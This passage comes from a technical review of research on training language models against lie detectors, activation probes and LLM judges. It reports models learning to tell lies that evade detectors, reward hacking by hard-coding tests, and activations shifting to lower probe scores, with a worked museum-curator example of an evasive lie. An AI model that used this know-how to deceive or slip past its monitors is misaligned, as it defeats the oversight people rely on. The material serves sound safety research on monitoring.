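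Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama models, mainly one with 8 billion parameters, in two ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the fixed pairs to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. For GRPO, they first trained a reward model to predict the reviewers' preferences. The policy then wrote eight answers to each prompt and learned from the reward model's scores for them.

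The detector had no further part in the training. It had also read the original model's activations, so the policy could gain nothing by changing its own. The policy could only learn to write lies that resembled the ones the detector had missed.

### What the models learned

The GRPO results depended heavily on the detector's true positive rate. The trained model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when it caught 57%. Deception rose abruptly, to above 85%, once the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies. With DPO, deception increased gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. One DPO model, trained with a detector that caught 82% of lies, lied in 15% of its answers.

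The original Llama model already lied in 22% of its answers, so the DPO figure is less impressive than it sounds. Some of those lies came in conversations where the background facts included someone forcing the model to lie. DPO mostly kept the model from lying more often, even though the labels often favoured lying.

One test conversation shows how the GRPO models evaded the detector. The model curates a virtual museum, and its records show that it made up a company's environmental achievement to improve an exhibit. A visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified the company's efforts. The detector put the probability that a plain "yes" was a lie above 0.999. A GRPO-trained model instead answered that the goals were part of the company's verified strategies and needed no independent verification, and the detector put the probability that this was a lie at 0.0006.

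Evasion was sometimes only partial. The model that lied 93% of the time told many lies that scored just under the threshold used in training but well above truthful answers. A developer could have caught these lies by lowering the threshold and accepting more false positives.

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the methods to exploration. GRPO samples several answers to the same question, so training can reinforce the kinds of lie that the reward model scores highly. DPO uses one fixed pair of answers per question, written by other models, which gives little information about why a particular lie succeeded. This explanation is plausible, but the two methods also differ in other ways. Running DPO on fresh pairs sampled from the policy would better test whether exploration is responsible.

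An earlier experiment allowed even less exploration. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tried to stop a model from praising poems more when the user said they liked them. They fitted a probe for sycophancy to a reward model's activations and subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward. They then sampled up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems and kept the one with the highest adjusted reward. Choosing from more comments made the results more sycophantic under the ordinary reward but less sycophantic under the adjusted one.

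This showed that a probe could correct a fault in a reward model. It provides little evidence about evasion, because Papadatos and Freedman never updated the weights of the model that wrote the comments. Selection could at most find a misleading comment among 32 that the model would have written anyway.

### How a KL penalty limits the incentive to lie

The other factor that Cundy and Gleave identified was the KL penalty. For a penalty of strength β, the best possible policy has an exact form:

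π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(y, x) / β) / Z(x)

Each response's new probability is its probability under the reference model π₀ times exp(R/β), divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all responses, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model produces one undetected lie for every 20 honest answers, and an undetected lie earns one more point of reward than an honest answer. The ratio of lies to honest answers becomes (1/20) · exp(1/β). At β = 1 this is 0.14, so about 12% of the answers are lies. At β = 0.2 it is 7.4, so 88% are lies. If both kinds of answer earn the same reward, the ratio stays at 1/20 for any β.

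The penalty therefore limits how far the model acts on the incentive to lie, but doesn't remove that incentive. With these starting odds, lies become as common as honest answers once lying earns β · ln 20, or about 3β, more reward than honesty. Cundy and Gleave normally used β = 0.1, so an advantage of about 0.3 points would make them equally common. The full one-point advantage would produce more than 1,000 lies for every honest answer.

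Yet their models were mostly honest at that β when the detector was good. This is probably because the policy learns from the reward model, which has to learn from the labels what an undetected lie looks like. A better detector leaves it fewer examples. In a version of the experiment that trained the reward model on the exact rewards, lowering the detector's true positive rate from 88% to 70% raised the share of undetected lies that the reward model recognised from about 35% to about 55%, and the policy's rate of deception from about 25% to about 90%.

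Cundy and Gleave doubted that such a modest improvement in the reward model could explain such a large rise in lying, but the exponential in the formula makes the rise less surprising. At β = 0.1, if the reward model's average preference for undetected lies grows from 0.2 to 0.4 points, undetected lies go from 27% to 73% of the answers. These figures are only illustrative, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group and training stops before it reaches the optimum.

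Their tests of different values of β changed the results in the direction the formula predicts. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a high β brought deception close to zero, while a β below 0.05 produced undetected lies about 90% of the time. At very low values, the answers also collapsed into a template that announced caution and then cited vague initial reports. With a detector that caught about 91% of lies, changing β made much less difference.

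DPO relies on the same formula, rearranged to give the reward as β · ln(π/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) call the first term DPO's implicit reward in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. In theory, DPO and GRPO would reach the same policy from the same preferences, so the greater honesty of models trained with DPO reflects how far training stops short of the optimum. Cundy and Gleave found that β had no clear effect on DPO, but they report this only for a detector that caught about 90% of lies, and with that detector β had little effect on GRPO either.

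A developer can therefore make honesty more likely by using a detector that catches more lies, limiting how much the model explores, or keeping it closer to an honest reference model. The last two also limit what else the model can learn. Cundy and Gleave note that DPO usually performs worse than methods that learn from the model's own samples, and that developers of reasoning models have been lowering β, which sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference.

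### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters to test whether larger models are better at finding the detector's blind spots. They adjusted the KL penalty to keep each policy about equally far from its reference model. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the smallest model to 14% in the largest.

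The larger reward models became better at favouring undetected lies, at least when the detector's true positive rate was 80% or less. But the larger reference models were more honest to begin with, which seems to have outweighed this. The measure counts only lies that get past a detector with a fixed threshold, so some of the improvement could come from lies being easier to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues also ran few experiments on the largest model.

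For a new task, it may be hard to obtain a detector that catches at least 90% of lies without also flagging many honest answers. A developer can always catch more lies by lowering the detector's threshold, but the number of false positives depends on how closely the examples used to fit the detector resemble the training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared detectors set to catch 90% of lies. A detector fitted to the same kind of conversation flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen. Detectors fitted to other collections of true and false statements flagged 3.7–14% for Llama and 43–67% for Qwen.

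The same problem arises when the developer trains the detector on text from other models but trains the policy on its own text. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this mismatch led the detector to flag more than half of the truthful answers when it was set to catch a high share of lies. Training the detector on the model's own lies helps, but doesn't make it reliable on new kinds of lie. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors trained on open models' own lies barely beat detectors that were only prompted when both were tested on unfamiliar cases.

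False positives matter here mainly because reviewing them costs money. The detector is meant to reduce the number of reviews, and Cundy and Gleave compare it with reviewing the same number of answers at random. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and a detector fitted to 300 lies catches 80% of the rest while flagging 5% of honest answers. Finding the 300 lies takes about 3,000 reviews, and checking the flagged answers takes another 15,000. Reviewing 18,000 random answers instead would catch only 15% of the lies, and a lie would earn 1.55 points on average, more than the 1 point for an honest answer. (The paper gives 1.475, but its formula gives 1.55.) With the detector, a lie earns −0.4 on average.

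That average holds only if the model can't predict which lies the detector will miss. A model that learns to tell only those lies earns 2 points every time, as the worst GRPO runs showed.

### Discarding or relabelling

A developer who can't afford careful reviews has two cheaper ways to use a flag. They can discard the flagged examples, or reverse their labels automatically so that the model learns to avoid the flagged responses. The choice affects honest responses that the detector flags by mistake as well as the lies it catches:

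| What the developer does with a flag | A lie the detector catches | An honest response flagged by mistake | A lie the detector misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the example | Teaches nothing | Teaches nothing | Reviewers still tend to reward it |
| Reject the response automatically | Teaches the model to avoid it | Teaches the model to avoid it | Reviewers still tend to reward it |
| Send it to a careful reviewer | Teaches the model to avoid it | Usually gets the right label | Reviewers still tend to reward it |

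Discarding flagged pairs can leave a dataset that favours lying. For example, if each of 1,000 pairs from Cundy and Gleave's data contains a lie, a detector that catches 90% of lies with no false positives flags 900 pairs. If the careful reviewer relabels those pairs, the labels favour the lie in about 180 of the 1,000. If the developer discards them, only the 100 pairs with undetected lies remain, and the labels favour the lie in 73 of them. The detector misses the same lies in both cases, but discarding removes the examples that would have taught the model to be honest.

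This case is extreme because every pair in the data contains a lie. In an ordinary dataset, most pairs contain no lies and remain after the developer discards the flagged pairs. They reduce the influence of the lies the detector missed, but the model still never trains on a pair in which an honest response is preferred to a lie the detector caught.

Automatic rejection keeps those lessons. Cundy and Gleave estimated that it would save 48,600 expensive reviews in a typical run. It gave similar results to careful review when the detector caught 50–90% of lies. Above 90%, deception seemed to rise again as false positives increased, though these were early results and one bad run may account for much of the rise. Hollinsworth and colleagues later found no such problem in larger experiments, even with false positive rates up to about 50%.

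False positives could still do harm that a deception rate doesn't measure. If the detector catches every lie but also flags many honest answers, the highest-reward policy is to tell the truth in a style the detector doesn't flag. The model would stay honest but would have learned to avoid the detector, which would make later readings harder to interpret.

#### Retraining a model with changed data

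*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) compared discarding preference pairs with reversing their labels to fix a fault that had arisen by accident. The fault was in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model with publicly released training data. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The cause appeared to be pairs in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the other refused.

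To find such pairs, Xiao and Aranguri subtracted the average activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred one. They ranked all 378,341 pairs by how closely this difference matched the direction of the harmful behaviour. They discarded or reversed the top-ranked pairs, retrained the model, and did the same with randomly chosen pairs as a control. Without any changes, the model gave harmful responses 7.6% of the time.

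| Pairs changed | Discard top-ranked | Reverse top-ranked | Discard random | Reverse random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.8% | 7.7% |
| 12,000 | 3.3% | 6.3% | 8.2% | 5.2% |
| 30,000 | 2.9% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% |

Reversing 30,000 labels gave the best result, a 78% reduction compared with 63% for discarding. With fewer pairs, discarding did better. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the model needs a minimum number of corrected pairs to overcome the remaining bad ones, but the results may also be partly due to chance. Their error margins cover differences between test prompts, not between training runs. The three runs with randomly discarded pairs varied by 1.5 points, more than the 1.2-point advantage of reversing 30,000 labels over discarding them.

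Reversing the labels also lowered the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 72.5% to 68.2% and made it refuse more safe requests. Reversing 30,000 random labels did about the same damage, which suggests that many of the top-ranked pairs had been correctly labelled. Discarding the top-ranked pairs left the mathematics score unchanged. So a developer should reverse labels only where the detector is rarely wrong or a reviewer has checked them, and discard the doubtful examples.

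#### When no example is to blame

Both approaches assume that particular examples cause the fault, but Blank and colleagues studied a case where they apparently didn't. They found that the share of correct answers OLMo 3 abandoned when the user objected rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. The training data contained no clear examples of this behaviour. Only 11 conversations involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was usually asking for an update that the model had missed.

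Discarding up to 60,000 pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's method had little effect. Which models wrote the responses mattered far more. In half of the data, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred responses and a very small one wrote the rejected ones, and the large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. Reversing all their labels reduced this to 0.6%, but would also teach the model to prefer the small model's worse answers.

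A detector that checks one example at a time can't do much about a fault spread this thinly. Developers may get better results by changing which models write the data. When Blank and colleagues trained only on the part of the data in which GPT-4.1 had chosen between responses from 23 models, the rate rose less than half as much as with the full dataset. Xiao and Aranguri found something similar with OLMo 2, where their largest reduction in harmful responses, 85%, came from removing everything written by the four models that contributed most to the top-ranked pairs.

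## Using the signal as a reward

When a developer uses a signal only to choose labels, the policy learns from a reviewer's judgement of each response. The developer can instead subtract the probe's score from the reward of every rollout. This needs no reviewer, and it covers whatever the policy is currently writing, including hacks that appear in no existing dataset. But nobody checks the probe's scores, so its mistakes directly affect the reward.

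### What the gradient does with the score

The developer now wants to maximise the average task reward minus λ times the average probe score. For a prompt x and a policy with weights θ, this is

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y | x) · [R(y) − λ · s_θ(y)]

The sum runs over every possible response y, R(y) is the task reward, and s_θ(y) is the probe score. The score depends on θ because the probe reads the policy's own activations, so an update could change a program's score without changing a word of the program. The product rule then gives a gradient with two terms:

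∇J = E[(R(y) − λ · s_θ(y)) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x)] − λ · E[∇ s_θ(y)]

E is an average over the policy's own rollouts, and the calculation uses ∇π = π · ∇ log π. The response term, which contains log π, makes responses with a high adjusted reward more likely. The activation term, which contains ∇s, changes the activations behind each response so that the response scores lower. The response term makes the model write a hard-coded program less often, while the activation term lowers the score of the same program.

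GRPO and similar methods treat every reward, including a probe score, as a plain number, so they drop the activation term even when the probe reads the policy itself. Adding the score to the loss keeps the term. Reading the score from a frozen copy removes it altogether, because the copy's weights never change, so a given text always gets the same score and ∇s is zero.

Dropping the activation term doesn't stop the activations from changing, because every update changes weights that also produce activations. Suppose the model tends to write a certain kind of program when its activations are low along the probe's direction. Those programs score low, so the response term makes them more likely, and the easiest way to do that may be to lower the activations. If the probe reads the policy's activations, later hacks then score lower too, which raises their reward and may strengthen the shift.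 If the probe reads a frozen copy instead, the policy's activations may still shift, but the shift can't change any scores.

A frozen copy doesn't stop the response term from reinforcing hacks that the probe misses.

### Four attempts at one task

Suppose the coding model makes four attempts at the prime-number task. Two are hard-coded, one is a real solution and one fails. With λ = 1, the adjusted reward is the task reward minus the probe score. Each advantage below is the adjusted reward minus the group's mean. This leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which wouldn't change the sign of any advantage.

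| Attempt | Task reward | Probe score | Adjusted reward | Advantage | Advantage if hack B scores 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.175 | −0.35 |
| Real solution | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.45 |
| Hack B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.075 | 0.45 |
| Failure | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.375 | −0.55 |

All three passing programs would have an advantage of 0.25 without the probe. Adding the probe leaves only the real solution with a positive advantage. But if the probe scores hack B at 0.1 instead of 0.8, training reinforces hack B as much as the real solution.

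Training can reinforce even the hacks that the probe catches. Suppose the real solution had been another failure with a score of 0.1. The two hacks would then have advantages of 0.075 and 0.175, and the failures −0.125 each, because the penalty removes most of the hacks' reward but still leaves it higher than the failures' reward. At λ = 2, the hacks' advantages become negative and the failures' become positive.

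A short calculation shows how large a penalty has to be. Let p be the chance that an honest attempt passes, and suppose that hacks always pass. If a flag costs c times the task reward, an honest attempt earns p − c · FPR on average and a hack earns 1 − c · TPR. Honesty pays better when

p > 1 − c · (TPR − FPR)

With a true positive rate of 90%, a false positive rate of 10% and a penalty of c = 1, honest attempts have to pass more than 20% of the time. If the true positive rate falls to 50%, they have to pass more than 60% of the time. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold to 20%, but it also doubles the reward an honest attempt loses when it is wrongly flagged.

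### Is an accurate probe enough?

Advocates of probe rewards make a statistical argument that they should work. Suppose an accurate probe flags 16 of 32 rollouts as hacks. Very few of the other 16 are missed hacks, so nearly all the rollouts that training reinforces are honest. Reinforcement learning amplifies existing differences between rollouts. If real differences in behaviour explain 99% of the variation in the score and probe errors explain 1%, and both are about equally easy to learn, the model should become honest much faster than it learns to exploit the errors.

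The example with correct scores fits this argument, but the version with one missed hack shows a gap in it. The argument covers all unflagged rollouts, whereas training mostly reinforces those that also pass the tests. Suppose 16 of the 32 rollouts are hacks, all of which pass, and 20% of the honest attempts pass. A probe with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% leaves an average of 1.6 hacks and 2.9 real solutions unflagged. More than a third of the rollouts that earn the full reward are then hacks, even though the probe classifies 90% of all rollouts correctly.

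The model also probably can't learn to solve the tasks and to evade the probe equally easily. Solving the prime task teaches it little about scheduling meetings, but a style of hard-coding that the probe misses may work on every task in the dataset, in which case many prompts would reinforce it. The argument is most convincing when the model can already solve most of its tasks and the probe's errors have nothing in common.

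Using the probe only for audits is also risky. Suppose ordinary training produces an honest model 60% of the time, a cheating model that the probe catches 30% of the time, and a cheating model that it misses 10% of the time. If the developer discards every model the probe catches and trains again, one in seven of the models that pass will be cheating. Training on the probe is therefore worse only if more than one in seven of the resulting models cheat undetected.

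### From three training runs to ten

The December 2025 experiment on Qwen3-4B, described earlier, seemed to support the optimistic argument. When a probe with an AUC of 99 supplied the penalty, the model did not learn to hack in any of three training runs. Screening with the same probe, which drops flagged rollouts instead of penalising them, failed in one of three runs.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) extended the experiment to ten runs per condition and twice as many training steps. It kept the coding task, in which a program can replace the function that tests it, and added two more tasks. This time the model learned to hack in most of the runs with a simple penalty, whether the penalty came from a probe or a large language model judge.

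The December probe was trained on examples of the same kind of hack, while the new one was trained on general examples of deception. In Wong and colleagues' test on coding hacks, the new probe caught 51% of them, with a false positive rate of 9.6%. The penalty was as large as the reward for a correct program, so c = 1, and by the formula above honest attempts would have to pass 59% of the time to earn more reward than hacking. For the judge, which caught 67% of hacks with a false positive rate of 3.5%, the figure is 36%. The model's honest attempts passed about 20% of the time at the start and about 35% by the time hacking usually broke out, so neither penalty was clearly large enough, even before the model adapted to it.

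Wong and colleagues also fitted a probe to hacks from three of their own unpenalised runs. It caught 92% of hacks, which lowers the required pass rate to about 13%. Using it as a penalty suppressed hacking. So the December result seems to have depended on having examples of the same hack that training would produce. A developer normally has those only after a run has gone wrong.

#### Errors that follow a pattern

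The researchers built artificial monitors by flipping correct labels at random, to separate a monitor's accuracy from the kind of errors it makes. A model in training can't learn to exploit random errors. Artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. Real monitors make consistent mistakes, and some models learned to write hacks that the monitors tended to miss.

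A second monitor may make the same mistakes as the one used in training. When a model trained against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30–34%. A developer who holds out another language model as an independent check should therefore measure how independent it is. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, although all the judges had performed similarly on a fixed test beforehand.

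#### Do the activations change?

Experiments on written reasoning couldn't show whether a reward penalty would also change a model's activations. Wong and colleagues could check this because their probe read the policy's activations directly. They ran the probe on the same text using activations from the trained model and from the original model. The trained model's scores were 0.24 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations had shifted even though training used the probe's score only as a number in the reward.

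The models first learned to hack by writing programs that the probe would have misjudged from the beginning. Their activations shifted only after hacking had become common. When the probe was fitted to real hacks, scores fell by 0.32 in new runs, even though the penalty was suppressing hacking. They didn't fall when the researchers repeated the three runs that had supplied the probe's examples.

The shift was also local. The penalty used a probe at layer 22 of 36, and scores fell sharply there and somewhat at layer 18, stayed the same at layer 9, and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. This is encouraging because a developer who trains on a probe at one layer might still be able to audit the model with probes at other layers. But Wong and colleagues tested only one small model, so anyone who wants to rely on this result should measure it again.

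A shift in activations isn't always a sign of cheating. In one run with a low threshold, the probe at first flagged about 60% of rollouts, all wrongly, because the model never hacked. The activations gradually shifted until the probe flagged almost nothing, which made it more accurate on those rollouts.

#### Penalty or screening

Suppose all four programs in a group are hacks and the probe misses one. A penalty that cancels the reward of flagged programs gives the missed hack an advantage of 0.75. Screening removes the three flagged programs and leaves nothing to compare the missed hack with, so the group has no effect on training. If the group also contains a failed attempt, the missed hack gets a positive advantage under either method.

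This fits the results. Screening with a probe did not shift the activations, but some runs still learned to hack by writing programs the probe had always misjudged. Screening with a judge had no advantage over a penalty.

Even perfect screening failed in four of ten runs. It removed only programs that replaced the tests and passed with a wrong answer. Programs that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training and earned full reward, so replacing tests became more common. Screening never teaches a model that a hack is bad, so it also has to remove similar behavior that looks harmless.

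Larger penalties suppressed hacking more reliably but shifted the activations more. When the penalty was proportional to the probe score and could reach twice the task reward, 40% of runs collapsed into responses that didn't attempt the problem. If the probe flags nearly every serious attempt, a program that does nothing can get the highest reward in its group.

Training on easier problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor. Without one, the share of runs that learned to hack fell from 100% to 60% when the model could initially solve 49% of its problems instead of 20%.

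Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to medical questions where the patient suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. A correct answer earned 1 point, and agreeing with a wrong suggestion earned 0.5. A probe for flattery, with an AUC of only 65, had no effect when used as an ordinary penalty. The researchers lowered its threshold until it caught 75% of bad answers (and wrongly flagged 48% of the others), switched to screening, and used easier questions. The rate of agreeing with wrong suggestions fell by 22.4 points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, while accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

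The project's claims have become more cautious over time. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a two-environment version presented in 2026, reports that models trained with its best methods matched models trained without a loophole and showed no significant increase in hacking. The conference abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* claims that hacking fell from 70–100% to 0%. The latest version claims only that some interventions return hacking to its level before training, and reports that none eliminated it without affecting performance.

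### Penalising a concept direction

Wu and Tang had better results on a similar loophole with their shortcut direction, which they built without any programming examples. They compare each rollout's shortcut score s with the others in its group:

z = (s − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

Rollouts with a below-average score keep their reward r. For the rest, the more successful of two versions changes it to

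r′ = r · (1 − α · σ(z))

where σ is the same function that turns a probe's weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. GRPO then computes the advantages from the changed rewards.

At α = 2, the setting Wu and Tang use, what they describe as a discount takes away more than the whole reward from every rollout with an above-average shortcut score. When z is positive, σ(z) is above 0.5, so r′ is negative. A successful hack earns 3.5 points before the penalty, and a program that runs but fails earns 0.5. At z = 1, the hack's reward becomes −1.6. With α = 1 it would be 0.9, still more than an unpenalised failure earns. This probably explains why hacking in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini fell from 84.0% to 24.9% when they raised α from 1 to 2. Their other version, which subtracts α · z from the reward, worked much less well. At α = 2 and z = 1, it leaves the hack with 1.5 points.

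Without a penalty, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time. The method reduced hacking from 78.9% to 15.1% in Llama-3.2-3B, and from 75–79% to 16–18% in two Qwen3 models. With a penalty from Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge instead, the rates were somewhat higher, at 31.6% for Phi and 23.6% for Llama. The share of test problems that Phi solved honestly rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, compared with 15.2% for a model trained without the loophole.

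If all the rollouts in a group are hacks, those with below-average scores keep their full reward, because each score depends on the rest of the group. The method therefore has to act before hacking becomes widespread, which may be one reason why some hacking remained. Wu and Tang write that they read the score at the last token of the prompt, but rollouts in a group share a prompt and would all have the same score. They presumably read a token of the response, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to check.

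They found that ordinary training, with or without the loophole, hardly changed the shortcut direction. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after training was at least 0.99, where 1 means identical. These models were trained without the penalty, so the result can't show whether the direction would change if it were part of the reward.

### Rewards from a frozen copy

The most encouraging result for probe rewards comes from *Features as Rewards*, where the probe scores come from a frozen copy of the model. The goal was to stop Google's Gemma-3-12B from inventing facts in long answers. Facts are normally checked by a person or a language model that can search the web, but this is too slow and expensive for every rollout. The Goodfire researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a sample of Gemma's claims with web searches, then fitted probes to predict its verdicts.

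A localisation probe finds the words that make up each factual claim in an answer, and a classification probe estimates whether the claim is false. If the estimate is high, the policy opens a separate exchange in which it maintains, retracts or corrects the claim. One reward probe scores retractions and another scores corrections, and both run on the frozen copy. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic, so nonsense gets a low reward even if the probe scores it highly.

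#### What the 58% consists of

The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 points, 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves. The other 10 came from the trained model making up fewer claims on its own, and only this part of the reduction remains if someone runs the model without the probes.

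The 58% reduction also depends on generating 32 versions of each correction and using the probes to choose one. Before training on the probes, the original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% when it had the same monitoring and placed its own corrections in its answers. About half of the 58% therefore comes from using probes while the model runs, which doesn't require training on them.

The 10-point improvement does not seem to come from making fewer claims, since the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. In 1,000 comparisons, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, so the general quality of the writing had hardly changed. Scores on most standard benchmarks stayed about the same, though one test of general knowledge fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

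*Features as Rewards* puts the cost of computing rewards for the first 300 training steps at $3,818, against an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search. Goodfire's web article about the paper gives a lower figure of about $2,500 for some 360 steps, but both are a small fraction of the Gemini estimate. The researchers could only estimate the cost of the Gemini option, not run it, so they couldn't compare their model with one trained on Gemini's rewards.

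#### Did the probes still work?

After training, the researchers ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations and used them to choose the best of 32 corrections. The system fixed or retracted essentially the same share of false claims as when the probes ran on the frozen copy. The classification probe, which was not used in the reward, also kept working. About 85% of the claims it flagged were false, and it flagged 56% of all the false claims.

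This is good evidence that training on a probe doesn't necessarily ruin it, but the test was fairly easy. The reward never depended on the policy's activations, so training put little pressure on them to change. Choosing the best of 32 corrections also requires only that the probes rank them correctly. The scores could all have shifted up or down together, which would make a fixed threshold unreliable without changing the choice. The researchers made this comparison on only one training run.

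In Gemini's evaluation, the corrections kept improving until about the end of training, which suggests that the policy had not learned to write text that misled the frozen copy. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so this evaluation would miss any errors the probes had learned from those labels. The researchers checked examples by hand to reduce that risk.

All of them work at Goodfire, which sells tools for training models, so independent tests matter here. The closest one is Wong and colleagues' third environment, in which Qwen3-4B writes one-paragraph biographies. The reward counts detail twice as heavily as accuracy, and the model learned to fill its paragraphs with invented dates and places. A simple penalty based on a hallucination probe had no effect on this. The improved version lowered the rate by only 9 points, while an improved judge lowered it by 86.

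The biography experiment differs from Goodfire's in almost every respect, so it isn't a replication. Its model is a third of the size of Goodfire's. Its probe was trained on an existing dataset of hallucinations instead of the model's own writing, and had an AUC of 68 on biographies, compared with 94 for Goodfire's classification probe on its own validation data. Unlike Goodfire's, the probe read the policy's activations, and its reward competed with a reward for invention. The result shows that a developer can't assume a ready-made hallucination probe will work as well as Goodfire's did.

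### Why the results differ

A probe's high accuracy before training doesn't guarantee that it will work as a reward. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, reports an extreme case. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a model with half a billion parameters to combine given numbers into an equation that equals a target. Their probe predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUC of 0.98. When they made the probe's score the only reward, the score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 in 100 steps, while the model's accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. The model had learned to write in the style of a correct solution. This is minor evidence from one very small model, but the failure is unambiguous because a program can check the arithmetic.

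Accuracy didn't collapse when Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe score by the result of that exact check, which limited wrong answers to a tenth of the maximum reward. They attribute the difference to how much "gradient access" the policy had to the probe. But both runs used the score only as a number, so neither had an activation term. More likely, accuracy didn't collapse because the exact check remained in the reward. They also report that steering along the probe's direction began to affect accuracy after the failed training. The effect was 8 points with about 100 samples per condition, or roughly 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

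Goodfire's reward also lacked an exact check, but it worked. One important difference is that its policy always had an honest way to earn a good score. Even when it didn't know when someone was born, it could retract the date it had given. A model that can't solve an arithmetic puzzle has no comparable option, so it can raise its score only by appearing to have solved it. This fits Nanda's guess about acceptable alternatives.

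The task reward also matters. Wong and colleagues' probes for flattery and hallucination were about equally poor, with AUCs of 65 and 68, but only the flattery probe worked. In the medical task, a correct answer earned twice as much as a flattering one, so the probe and the task reward both favored correct answers. In the biography task, models that invented facts earned an average of 2.42 points, while those that the best judge had kept more accurate earned 1.64. The probe's signal had to outweigh that difference, but it caught only about 30% of the hallucinations that appeared as models learned to invent facts.

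It is harder to say how much the frozen copy contributed. Goodfire used one and succeeded, while Wong and colleagues mostly failed with simple probe penalties applied to the policy itself, but those experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect. Yeung and Ramaswamy's project doesn't settle the question because they replaced their "frozen" reference model with the latest version of the policy at every round, so it could drift along with the policy. A proper test would train the same model twice with the same probe, applied to the policy in one run and to a fixed copy in the other.

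A frozen copy also processes the policy's text using only knowledge from before training, so it may not represent what the policy has learned since. If the policy learns during training that a test is faulty and then writes that the test is sound, the copy's activations may contain no sign of a lie, because the copy has no information about the fault. This matters little for detecting hard-coding, since the evidence is in the program. For deception, a developer may have to choose between a reading that training can distort and one that misses what the policy has learned.

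## Putting the signal in the loss or altering activations during training

When a probe's score is part of the loss, the gradient passes through the probe, so training can use a single flagged hack to change the weights in a way that makes the same hack score lower. If the score is part of the reward instead, training can reinforce an undetected hack only after the model has written one. Other methods change the activations during training instead of scoring them.

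### Lowering the score without changing the behaviour

With a linear probe, the penalty is λ(w · h), and its gradient with respect to the activation h is λw. Each training step therefore pushes the activation in the direction −w, whatever text the model is generating.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h₁ and h₂. Later layers make the model hard-code the answers whenever h₁ is above 2, and h₂ has no effect. But h₂ happened to be higher in the hacks the developer collected, so the probe's weights are w = (0.8, 0.6).

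| Case | Activation | Score | Hard-codes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program | (1, 0) | 0.8 | No |
| Hack before training | (3, 1) | 3.0 | Yes |
| After moving 1 unit against w | (2.2, 0.4) | 2.0 | Yes |
| After moving 2 units against w | (1.4, −0.2) | 1.0 | No |
| If only h₂ changes | (3, −3) | 0.6 | Yes |

The first unit of movement lowers the score by a third without changing the behaviour. The second unit would stop the hard-coding if there were no other pressure. But hard-coding passes the tests, so the task loss pushes h₁ back up. Nothing pushes h₂ back up, so it can fall until the hack scores lower than an honest program.

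If the weights were (1, 0), the score could fall only if h₁ did. To lower the score, the model would have to stop hard-coding, or its later layers would have to get the same information elsewhere. A real activation has thousands of numbers, and a probe usually puts weight on many of them that have little to do with the behaviour.

If the penalty uses the probe's probability p instead of the raw score, the gradient becomes λ · p(1 − p) · w, which is smallest when the probe is most certain. At p = 0.99 it is about 4% as large as at p = 0.5, so a blatant hack gets less correction than a borderline one.

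A commenter on Nanda's essay guessed that a penalty in the reward would do wider damage than one in the loss. The loss penalty would train the model to exploit one probe's weaknesses and probably leave other probes working, while reinforcement learning might teach it to evade many probes.

### A toxicity penalty in the loss

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) put a probe in the loss and measured how well old and new probes worked afterwards. They used a version of Gemma-3-1B without safety training and had it respond to toxic online comments. A text classifier labelled the responses, and the researchers fitted each probe to the average layer 20 activations for 500 of these responses.

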